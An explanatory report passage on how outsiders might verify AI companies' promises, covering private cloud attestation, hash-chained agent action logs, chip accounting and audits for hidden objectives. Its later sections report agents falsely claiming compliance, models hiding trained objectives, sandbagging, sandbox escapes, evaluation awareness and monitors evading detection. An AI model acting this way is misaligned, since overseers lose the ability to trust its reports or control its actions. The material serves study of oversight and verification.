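The root depends on every entry. If the operator changes or deletes an old entry, it can no longer show that the earlier list is the beginning of the current one, and anyone who saved the earlier root can prove the tampering. A dishonest operator might instead keep two lists, one for researchers and another, with an extra entry, for the phone of a person it wants to watch. Each list would look consistent by itself, so someone would have to compare the two roots to notice that they differ. The tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let anyone with a suitable Mac check the consistency of Apple's list.

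WhatsApp's list is simpler. Cloudflare, an internet services company, keeps it as an ordinary log without a hash tree and numbers the signatures consecutively. A gap in the numbers might reveal a missing entry, but outsiders mostly have to trust Cloudflare's record-keeping. That is still better than trusting Meta alone, because Meta can't get a signature for new software without Cloudflare.

### Apple's five requirements

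Apple set five requirements for PCC:

| Requirement | What it means | One way PCC supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use a request only to answer it, and keep nothing afterwards | Each restart replaces the keys to the server's storage, which makes old data unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just rules for staff | The equipment that distributes requests has no keys to decrypt them |
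| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even in an emergency | Servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one user without attacking the whole system | Another company's relay hides the user's internet address |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Phones send data only to servers running listed software |

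Non-targetability protects small groups that a random sample would probably miss, such as the fifty legislators in the earlier example. PCC routes requests without information about who sent them, so an attacker can't steer the legislators' requests to a server it controls. An attacker whose servers can decrypt 1% of all requests can read only about 1% of the legislators' requests, and would have to compromise most of the system to read most of them. Apple expects that such a wide attack would probably be detected.

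The attacker might still recognise a legislator from the text of a request that happens to reach its servers. The American security firm Trail of Bits notes in *PCC*, its review of the 2024 announcement, that there is virtually no way to filter out all the personal details people include in their requests.

### Restricting instead of searching

The phone withholds messages from any server that can't show it is running listed software, rather than searching for evidence that Apple has read them. Iraq could omit a nuclear plant from its declaration and go on using it, but if Apple leaves a version of its server software off the public list, phones won't send that software any data. An operator that wants to read users' messages therefore has to list the software that does it or find a way to cheat the attestation.

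In the formula for an empty search, better inspection raises the detection probability, d, while a restriction lowers p, the prior probability that the promise was broken. If a restriction lowers p from 20% to 1%, even a verifier with no useful way to search ends up with a 1% probability of a broken promise instead of 20%.

Checking whether the restriction works also requires a search. But a flaw in published software, unlike a copied message, stays there for anyone to find, possibly before an attacker uses it. Apple lets researchers run the server software on their own computers and offers up to $1 million for the most serious discoveries. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used these tools to find a flaw that could have leaked sensitive information, and received $150,000. The flaw is recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026).

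The features that protect users' privacy also make past breaches harder to detect. Apple's servers keep no requests and no general log, so an investigator would have little evidence of whether anyone exploited a flaw before Apple fixed it.

### Apple's software in Google's data centres

Apple originally made PCC's chips, wrote its software and kept its list. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A company that controls those keys could, in principle, make a server attest to software it wasn't running.

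In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, with Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised now needs attestation from at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. A root of trust is the hardware and keys on which the rest of the attestation depends. If an attacker had a 1% chance of compromising each root, and the two were independent, the chance of compromising both would be one in 10,000. The real chance may be much higher, because Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies and a government might order two of them to cooperate.

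Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which should make it harder to add a tampered machine. Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host computers, so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the protected system. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's part of the work. This arrangement divides control, since Google physically holds the machines while Apple decides which software its devices will accept. But Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

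The new arrangement still requires users to trust the phone. Apple writes the software that compares the hashes, and could release an update that skips the comparison. Researchers have some chance of catching this, because Apple has published source code for the checking program and the update would be on devices Apple doesn't control.

### What the auditors found

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI to do tasks such as summarising their messages. Its servers run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas that the rest of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly addressed four. It left the remaining eight, all low-severity or informational, unfixed and gave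 its reasons for each.

In two of the flaws that Trail of Bits describes, the server accepted inputs that the fingerprint did not cover. An attacker with enough access could have used those inputs to make the server leak messages. The phone would still have accepted the attestation, because the listed software was there with the correct hash.

Trail of Bits considers these flaws mistakes in implementation, not in the basic idea, though it expects other companies to make similar ones. Nobody can tell from the count how many flaws the auditors missed. Meta had no obvious reason to plant any of the 28, and a company that wanted a backdoor would presumably make it harder to find.

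NCC Group, another security firm, spent 100 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute in 2025, including 15 on its public summary. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. These findings don't show that Google's service is safer than WhatsApp's, because the two audits covered different things. For example, NCC Group didn't examine the AMD-based platform that isolates some of Google's servers, or the phone apps that use the service.

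A more important difference is that, in Google's design at the time, Google's own systems checked the attestation. The phone encrypted its request with a key it already knew, and those systems decided whether a server had proved its identity and could have the request decrypted. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection from a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. They think Google will unavoidably have this power because it also designs and builds the chips that run the model. Google therefore promised more than its auditors could confirm when it said that "not even Google" can get at the data.

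The auditors also depended on Google for much of their evidence. They wanted to know whether a program that crashed would save a copy of its memory, which might contain users' data. They didn't have permission to check this themselves, so they watched over a shared screen while Google demonstrated crashes in three programs. According to Google's documentation, only these three handled raw user data, but the auditors couldn't feasibly confirm that no other program did. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 were similarly limited, because they inspected only the facilities that Iraq had declared.

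At that stage, only auditors whom Google gave access to its internal systems could verify the components. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from the phone and the server.

Apple commissions a quarterly audit of its controls for preparing and protecting PCC's servers. EY (2026) judged these controls effective for the year to April 2026. EY didn't examine physical security at three outside companies that help house the equipment, and gave no opinion on Apple's AI services. The report is intended only for Apple, its business customers and members of one of its research programmes, so ordinary users aren't supposed to rely on it.

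### Chips, buildings and software nobody can rebuild

Attestation requires trusting the makers of the hardware. A chip designer could add a hidden channel that leaks data, and hashing the software wouldn't reveal it. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats its design has to resist. In principle, servers could compute on data without decrypting it, or several companies could each process a disguised share of a request. These methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that a modern AI request takes millions to billions of times more computation.

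Someone with physical access to a server has other ways to get at users' data. Trail of Bits notes that the AMD technology WhatsApp uses doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Some data also moves unencrypted between Meta's graphics chips. To protect it, Meta relies partly on the speed of the connection and the lack of commercially available equipment to intercept it. That defence is reasonable against a thief with ordinary tools, but it is weak against an agent that can build its own interception equipment.

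Apple makes more effort to detect physical tampering with its own servers. It takes high-resolution images of their components during manufacture and fits each server with a tamper switch. Several teams check the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Users can't repeat these checks, so they have to trust the people who carried them out.

Researchers usually read source code, but servers run a binary, which another program produces from that code. If outsiders can rebuild the binary and get the same hash as the server's, they know that the server runs the code they read. Otherwise, they have to analyze the binary itself, which is much slower. Trail of Bits found that complete rebuilding remained difficult for WhatsApp's system. Apple publishes the binary of every PCC version but the source code of only some security-critical parts.

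Even when the hashes match, people still have to understand what the software does. A far more capable company or AI system could write a back door that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and the software's hash would still match. Reviewers might find the back door if the software is published, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

### What leaves by other routes

When WhatsApp's assistant needs recent information from the web, the model writes a search query. The server sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary computers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each request to five searches of 100 characters each, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets people see the queries or turn searching off. But 500 characters are enough to reveal an illness and the name of the person who has it. Users can also turn on reports, which are off by default, of what their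 phone sent to the service and the attestations it received. These reports give users some evidence of their own.

Some requests from Apple users may go to ChatGPT, which runs outside Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so none of PCC's protections apply to them there.

A company could keep its promise not to read messages and still learn a fair amount about who uses the service and when. Google's encryption hid the content of a request but not its length, and Anderson and colleagues warned that the timing of requests might sometimes reveal who had sent them. Google replied that its many simultaneous users made this difficult. Some WhatsApp features connect the phone directly to a server once the system has chosen one, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta.

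A service's promise may also become harder to keep as the company adds features. NCC Group's 2025 audit described servers that never wrote user data to storage. In September 2026, Google added a persistent memory that works across a user's devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Unlike data that is never stored, these memories need protection from attackers for as long as they exist, and the audit can't show how good that protection is because it was done before the memory was added.

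Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the software on its servers, but keeps the AI models and their system prompts (standing instructions) private. It puts their hashes on the list, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but can't read it. In the book-shopping experiment, the assistant's hidden aim was in a system prompt. A service could pass every check on its software and keep every message private while its model secretly tried to change users' beliefs.

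## Logs of AI agents' actions and accounts of their computing

A chatbot only writes replies, but an AI agent can also send email, post on websites, edit files and pass work to other agents. An action log records these acts. If a verifier has a complete log and can read the messages it lists, they can check a promise not to persuade much more easily, by looking for forbidden messages instead of signs that people changed their minds.

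### What goes into a log and who writes it

Two drafts from 2026 show what a log of an AI agent's actions might contain. Individuals submitted both to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and neither is an adopted standard. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which each entry gives the time, the agent's identity, the kind of action, its outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before or after the action. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a smaller record with much the same core fields and lists seven other drafts for similar records.

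The drafts differ on who may write the log. Sahu expects software that enforces rules on the agent to write it, not the agent itself. Sharif lets an agent write its own log if no outside authority has vouched for its identity. For other agents, Sharif says a separate component should write the log, such as a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through.

An agent's account of its actions can be badly wrong. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Two other models never did this, but the sample included only 10 runs from one and 5 from the other. Models that broke more rules also tended to disclose it less often, so self-reports are least useful for checking the agents most likely to break rules.

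Sharif argues that a recorder separate from the agent has no incentive to leave anything out. That is reasonable if the verifier distrusts only the agent. But if a company has made the pledge and runs both the agent and the gateway that logs the agent's actions, the log is only as trustworthy as the company.

For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires a log entry before and after any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. If a gateway holds each message until it has written the first entry, the log will include every message sent through it. The verifier then has to find out whether the agent can reach people another way, such as through a second network connection or a helper agent elsewhere.

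### Four entries and a missing fifth

Both drafts link the entries with hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that a phone uses to check a cloud server's software. Every entry after the first contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a short log, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

| Entry | Action | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
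|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the contact list | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Send a message to Ana | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Send a message to Ben | b940 | 2f6a |
| 4 | End the session | 2f6a | e853 |

If someone changes "Ana" to "Eva" in entry 2, the entry's hash changes from b940 to, say, 51d7. Entry 3 still contains b940, so the verifier can see that the log was altered. If someone deletes entry 3 instead, entry 4 still contains 2f6a, which doesn't match the hash of entry 2.

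A forger who changes an entry could try to recalculate all the later hashes. Signatures make this harder, because the recorder signs each entry with a secret key that the forger would need to sign the new versions. But anyone who has the key, possibly the operator, can rewrite the log from any point. Someone without the key can still cut off the end of the log, because entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain even if entry 4 is removed. Sharif's format reduces this problem by specifying a closing entry with a count of the entries, but a crash can also leave a session without one.

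The log is better protected if the recorder regularly sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider. If the outsider has the hash "e853" and the count 4, the operator can't later present three entries, or four different ones, without the outsider noticing.

Now suppose the agent also sent Carla a message by a route the recorder couldn't see. Nothing in the table changes. The hashes match, the signatures are valid and the outsider's copy agrees with the operator's. As Sahu writes, "Actions that were never recorded leave no trace." The chain can support a claim that nobody without the key has altered the log. But checking a pledge to abstain depends on the log containing everything the agent did, and the chain can't support that claim.

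If the log is supposed to contain a hash of every message the agent sends, and a recipient keeps a message, the verifier can hash the recipient's copy and look for a match. If one message in 100 is missing from the log, a random sample of about 300 messages kept by recipients has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. But recipients can only supply the messages if they know which ones came from the agent, so this check works poorly when the agent uses covert accounts.

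### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The legal category "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and policing, as well as systems intended to influence elections. A general assistant that shifts its users' opinions may fall outside the category if it isn't sold for that purpose.

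These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Sharif's draft of 19 August still gives the original date.

Even then, the Act will do little to protect a verifier from a dishonest operator. Sahu points out that the Act doesn't prescribe a common record format with protection against tampering. A company might meet the logging requirement with records it could secretly edit.

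### From an action to its meaning

A log entry that reads "sent a message" doesn't show whether the message was meant to persuade anyone, or whether it did. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only their hashes. Sahu gives similar advice, because auditors outside the company may keep these records for years. A verifier would therefore have to get the messages from a separate store, and could use the hashes to confirm that the operator had supplied the right ones. If the operator has erased a message to comply with privacy law, the verifier may know that it existed but be unable to read it.

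Reading an agent's messages may not be enough to tell whether it broke a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks where an action broke an organisation's rules because of facts the agent couldn't see. The agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky runs. Adding general rules to their instructions reduced this to 122, but the agents still lacked the facts to apply those rules. A reviewer who sees only what the agent saw has the same difficulty. For example, a message recommending a clinic looks like ordinary advice until the reviewer learns that the clinic's owner also controls the agent.

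Influence can also be spread over many individually harmless entries. Suppose an agent sends people one accurate news article a day. An even-handed selection would favour each of two parties half the time, but this agent favours one of them 60% of the time. No single entry reveals the tilt, and a verifier would need about 200 articles to detect it with the same 95% confidence and 80% power as in the earlier polling example. That many articles are easy to collect if the agent has thousands of readers.

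The verifier does have to think of sorting the articles by party and know that half is the right baseline. A more careful agent might tilt its selection on only one topic, and only for undecided voters. As with the sponsored books, about five in every 100 topics would look tilted by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

### Reviewers and long logs

People don't seem to be very good at reviewing agents' logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they used an existing display of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A verifier who used this display and found no sign of a broken promise might therefore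 be more confident that the agent had kept it, without being more likely to be right.

Reviewers can check compliance much more reliably if the rule is about which tools the agent used. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared agents' written output with logs of their tool calls. Nine people who saw only the text judged 29 items, and their majority verdict was wrong on all 15 in which the agent had followed its instructions. Six AI models given the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 33%. A program that checked the tool-call log was at least 95% accurate. But a program can't check for persuasion in the same way, because an honest agent and a manipulative one may use the same email tool.

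An agent's written reasoning is another source of evidence. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) analysed 6,743 violations in which agents recommended suppliers that lacked a required certificate. In 96% of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning. In the other 4%, it justified its choice only by cost, quality or delivery, so a reviewer would have seen no sign of a violation in the reasoning. That share would probably be larger among agents trying to hide what they did. Sharif's format keeps at most a hash of the reasoning, so reviewers would need to get the original text elsewhere.

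AI auditors can read far more than people can, but their results vary. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) staged attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, by planting instructions in long sessions. It measured how often AI auditors blocked the resulting actions. The best auditor, running on GPT-5.5, caught 89% of them in the Claude Code sessions and 68% in the Codex sessions. Another caught only 15–20%, though it raised fewer false alarms. A third caught 44–47% and wrongly blocked 16–33% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were forbidden, only about one in 340 of the third auditor's alarms would be correct, even at the better end of both ranges.

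Detection also depends on the length of the session. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven AI monitors, and two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, which nothing in their short-session results predicted. A verifier therefore can't assume that a detection probability measured on short examples holds for an agent that works for days. Nor can any reviewer find a violation that leaves the record unchanged. In the same experiments, when transcripts gave no information about which class a case belonged to, accuracy stayed at about 50% for any length between 2 and 64 turns.

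In *TRAIL* (2025), the best model scored 11% at finding errors in 148 agent records. AI reviewers have probably improved since then, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. None of these experiments hid a slow campaign of persuasion among thousands of ordinary messages. Such a campaign would probably be harder to find than a planted instruction, because the reviewer would have to notice a pattern across messages that are each acceptable on their own.

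### Accounting for the chips

An operator could also run a second copy of the agent on computers that have no recorder. To rule this out, a verifier has to account for the computers themselves. Several recent reports explain how states might do this to verify an agreement about AI. Much of this work is about developing powerful models, but the same methods could help a verifier look for hidden persuasion.

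Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework from the IAEA. The verifier checks that declared computing work is described accurately and follows the rules. It also checks that the declarations are complete, meaning that known data centres do no undeclared work and there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence for these checks: security features inside chips, devices that monitor network links, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

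Computing is useful to count because the supply is limited. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that every chip a verifier can account for leaves less capacity for secret work. If a state has 100,000 chips and 95,000 are shown to be doing permitted work, any forbidden work has to fit on the other 5,000. A log of messages can't be used this way because there is no known total to subtract from. The total number of chips may also be wrong, because the state could make chips secretly or use powerful gaming chips that nobody counted.

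Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, while an operator could divide its work among many small sites.

A verifier can use a device called a network tap to copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between chips would require new versions of the hardware that connects them. In one design from Harack and colleagues, network equipment records fingerprints of the data. The operator later supplies the data to a neutral data centre, where software checks it against the fingerprints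 and releases only the result. This would let a state prove what its chips had done without showing a rival its models.

The verifier can re-run a random sample of the declared work on trusted computers and check whether the results approximately match. This could expose a secret system prompt like the one in the book-shopping experiment, because the model would usually write something different without it. If the operator rarely used the prompt, finding it would take a very large sample. Re-running can't reveal an aim built into the model itself, because the repeated run would reproduce it.

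Re-running also requires someone to keep the conversations until the verifier has chosen its sample. Apple's private cloud service doesn't keep requests after answering them, so nobody could check it this way. A company may therefore have to weaken its promise not to watch users if it wants to prove that it isn't persuading them.

**Adding up the capacity.** Finally, the verifier compares the computing that the chips could have done with the computing that the declared work needed. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

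chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips are busy for a day, or 240,000 chip-hours. Declared work that would fill all of that time at 40% efficiency would need only about 218,000 chip-hours at 44%. A verifier who can't tell which figure is right can't rule out about 22,000 chip-hours of secret work, equivalent to about 900 chips running all day.

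The verifier could assume the higher figure, so that an operator can't hide work by running more efficiently than it admits. But an honest operator that achieved 40% would then seem to have 900 chips doing something secret. Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by using measurements such as power consumption and by helping honest operators become more efficient. Small differences will remain. They mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the computing speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, and 1% of 10,000 chips is 100 chips.

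### What could work today

The three reports agree that verifiers could start with people and simple inspections, but that the more technical methods aren't ready:

| Report | Possible at the time | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors counting chips, if states let them in | The vast majority of methods, which need years of research first |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on data-centre computing | Rules on data-centre computing, which a few years of serious effort could make verifiable |
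| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network taps and sensors, which a violator could probably get around without substantial progress |

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about devices outside the chips, and think states might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues emphasize unsolved technical problems more, such as fake results that pass a partial re-run. Verification also depends on states agreeing to admit inspectors or install the equipment. Without such access, a verifier would rely mainly on satellite images, public information and its own intelligence agencies.

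The methods that are ready now depend on people disclosing what they know. Training a leading model involves hundreds of people, so a large secret project has many possible whistleblowers. But a secret persuasion campaign on 100 chips might need only a handful of people, and Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would be robust for such small operations.

### How many messages 100 chips could write

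Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Persuasion needs much less. AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 300 tokens make a message of roughly 225 words. Assume that a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, although the real speed depends heavily on the model and the hardware. In a day, 100 chips could then write:

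100 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 8.64 billion tokens

8.64 billion / 300 = 28.8 million messages

The result changes in proportion to the assumed speed:

| Unaccounted chips | Messages a day at 100 tokens a second | Messages a day at 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.46 million | 4.6 million |
| 100 | 2.9 million | 28.8 million |
| 900 | 26 million | 259 million |

The 16 chips in the top row come from a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit suits the treaty's purpose, which is to stop the training of much more capable models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations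 to train. At 40% efficiency, 100 H100s would need more than three years to do that many. But an operator who already had a trained model could start writing messages on the same chips immediately.

Some proposed safeguards deliberately leave this possibility open. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could then answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. At about four bytes per token, 28.8 million messages come to 35 gigabytes a day, or a little over 3 megabits a second, which is less than many people use to watch a film online. A verifier who measured only the amount of traffic would have little chance of noticing the messages.

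Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could hide within the sensors' margin of error, and that testing a company's public AI products wouldn't reveal a private disinformation farm. They think network taps and security features in the chips might eventually cover small deployments, because these could show what each chip is doing instead of estimating it from outside. These methods are also among those that need the most research.

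But writing messages is only part of a persuasion campaign. At the assumed speed, a single chip could have written every comment in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, including all 16 candidates for each one, in under two and a half hours. Posting them took the researchers four months, during which Reddit banned most of their accounts. A campaign like that needs little computing, but it also needs accounts that people will read and believe, which are much harder to get. A verifier who can't find the last 100 chips may have a better chance of finding the accounts, using the kinds of login and payment records that have exposed other covert campaigns.

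## Testing an AI model for a concealed aim

Even a company that keeps detailed logs can miss something in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that had been overlooked. Examining the model itself might avoid this problem. If an auditor could establish that a model does not aim to influence people, a verifier would have less need to read everything the model sends.

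An audit of this kind may reveal that a model would persuade people if it had the chance, but it can't show whether the model has broken a pledge by doing so. The aim may also be in a system prompt, as the shopping assistant's was, and an auditor who tested the model without that prompt would probably miss it.

### Four teams and a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to investigate it. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.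 They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and to hide its objective when asked about it. It also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

The teams had three days and knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three teams could talk to the model, examine its internal workings and search its training data. All three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer can, and did not find the objective.

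The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways and searched the training data for passages that might explain its odd answers. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The fourth team's failure suggests that outsiders with only chat access are at a serious disadvantage, though one failure can't show how large it is.

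Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to AI auditors. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) used a much wider range of planted behaviours. Its 56 models each have one of 14 behaviours that they don't confess to, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and further training against confessing made models harder to audit. Anthropic's 2025 model had learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

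Auditors have also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In December 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting it. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably pick those out. Extra training brought out the abilities the sandbagging models had hidden, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so treating any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms.

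### From planted aims to aims nobody planted

The three successes in Anthropic's first experiment don't give a detection probability that a verifier could use elsewhere. Three out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true chance of success as low as 37%, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. That range applies only to one objective in one model. All four teams also examined the same model, which had a concealed aim, so the experiment didn't measure a false alarm rate.

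More teams and more planted aims would narrow the range, but they wouldn't make planted aims representative. Researchers can plant only aims they have thought of, and their methods may leave clues. In the 2025 experiment, the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. There might be no such documents for an aim that emerged by accident in ordinary training. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor examining a normal product may stop after a few days of finding nothing.

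Jordan Taylor, first author of UK AISI's 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, thinks auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it. Taylor considers other cases much harder, such as a model that misbehaves only under particular conditions and is unaware of doing so. A real concealed aim could be of either kind, and nobody knows how common each is.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a concealed aim, and the audit has a 5% false alarm rate and finds 42% of planted aims, as the combined AI auditors did. If the audit found unplanted aims at the same rate, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 13%. If it missed half of unplanted aims entirely and found 42% of the other half, its detection rate would be 21%, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 17%. The verifier can't tell from the experiments which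 case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that serious misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in its models. To support this, the report combines four narrower claims, and in each it rates the danger only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training Anthropic actually used, and its tests of the finished models.

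Combining four moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they can fail separately, but the same weakness could affect several of them. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the tests of the current models and much of the good experience with earlier ones are less reassuring. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

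### Models that suspect a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model with this ability can hide what else it can do or appear more cooperative than it is. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

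This doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those cases. An honest model may wonder whether a situation is real and act the same way regardless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also treats a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use as separate from its ability to do so, since a model may be able to tell without mentioning it.

The worst case is a model with a concealed aim that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of scenarios, then only 40 of 1,000 scenarios without misbehaviour show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, 40 such scenarios would limit its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting only to 7.5% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if it had suspected nothing in all 1,000.

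Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

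Awareness of being tested could in principle explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 had the same tendencies as Mythos 5 but suppressed them whenever it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to lower the rate from 39% to 3.1%. UK AISI's figure of 96% makes this possible, although it comes from different tests and includes cases where the model only considered that it might be being tested.

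Another model, Opus 5.5, provides some evidence that training helped. It went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, even though it seems somewhat less influenced by awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits, a judge concluded that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema (2026) gives these figures in a critical post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

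One way to estimate the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In one environment where the model could cheat, it did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main comparison covers only one environment. The comparison may also understate the effect, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs where the prompt didn't mention one.

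Researchers can't reliably measure a model's awareness that it is being tested by counting how often the model mentions it. In its review of the evidence, *where we are on evaluation awareness* finds that this awareness tends to rise during training while models mention it less. One likely reason they mention it less is that Anthropic accidentally trained some models on whether their written reasoning looked good, which may have taught them to leave things out of it.

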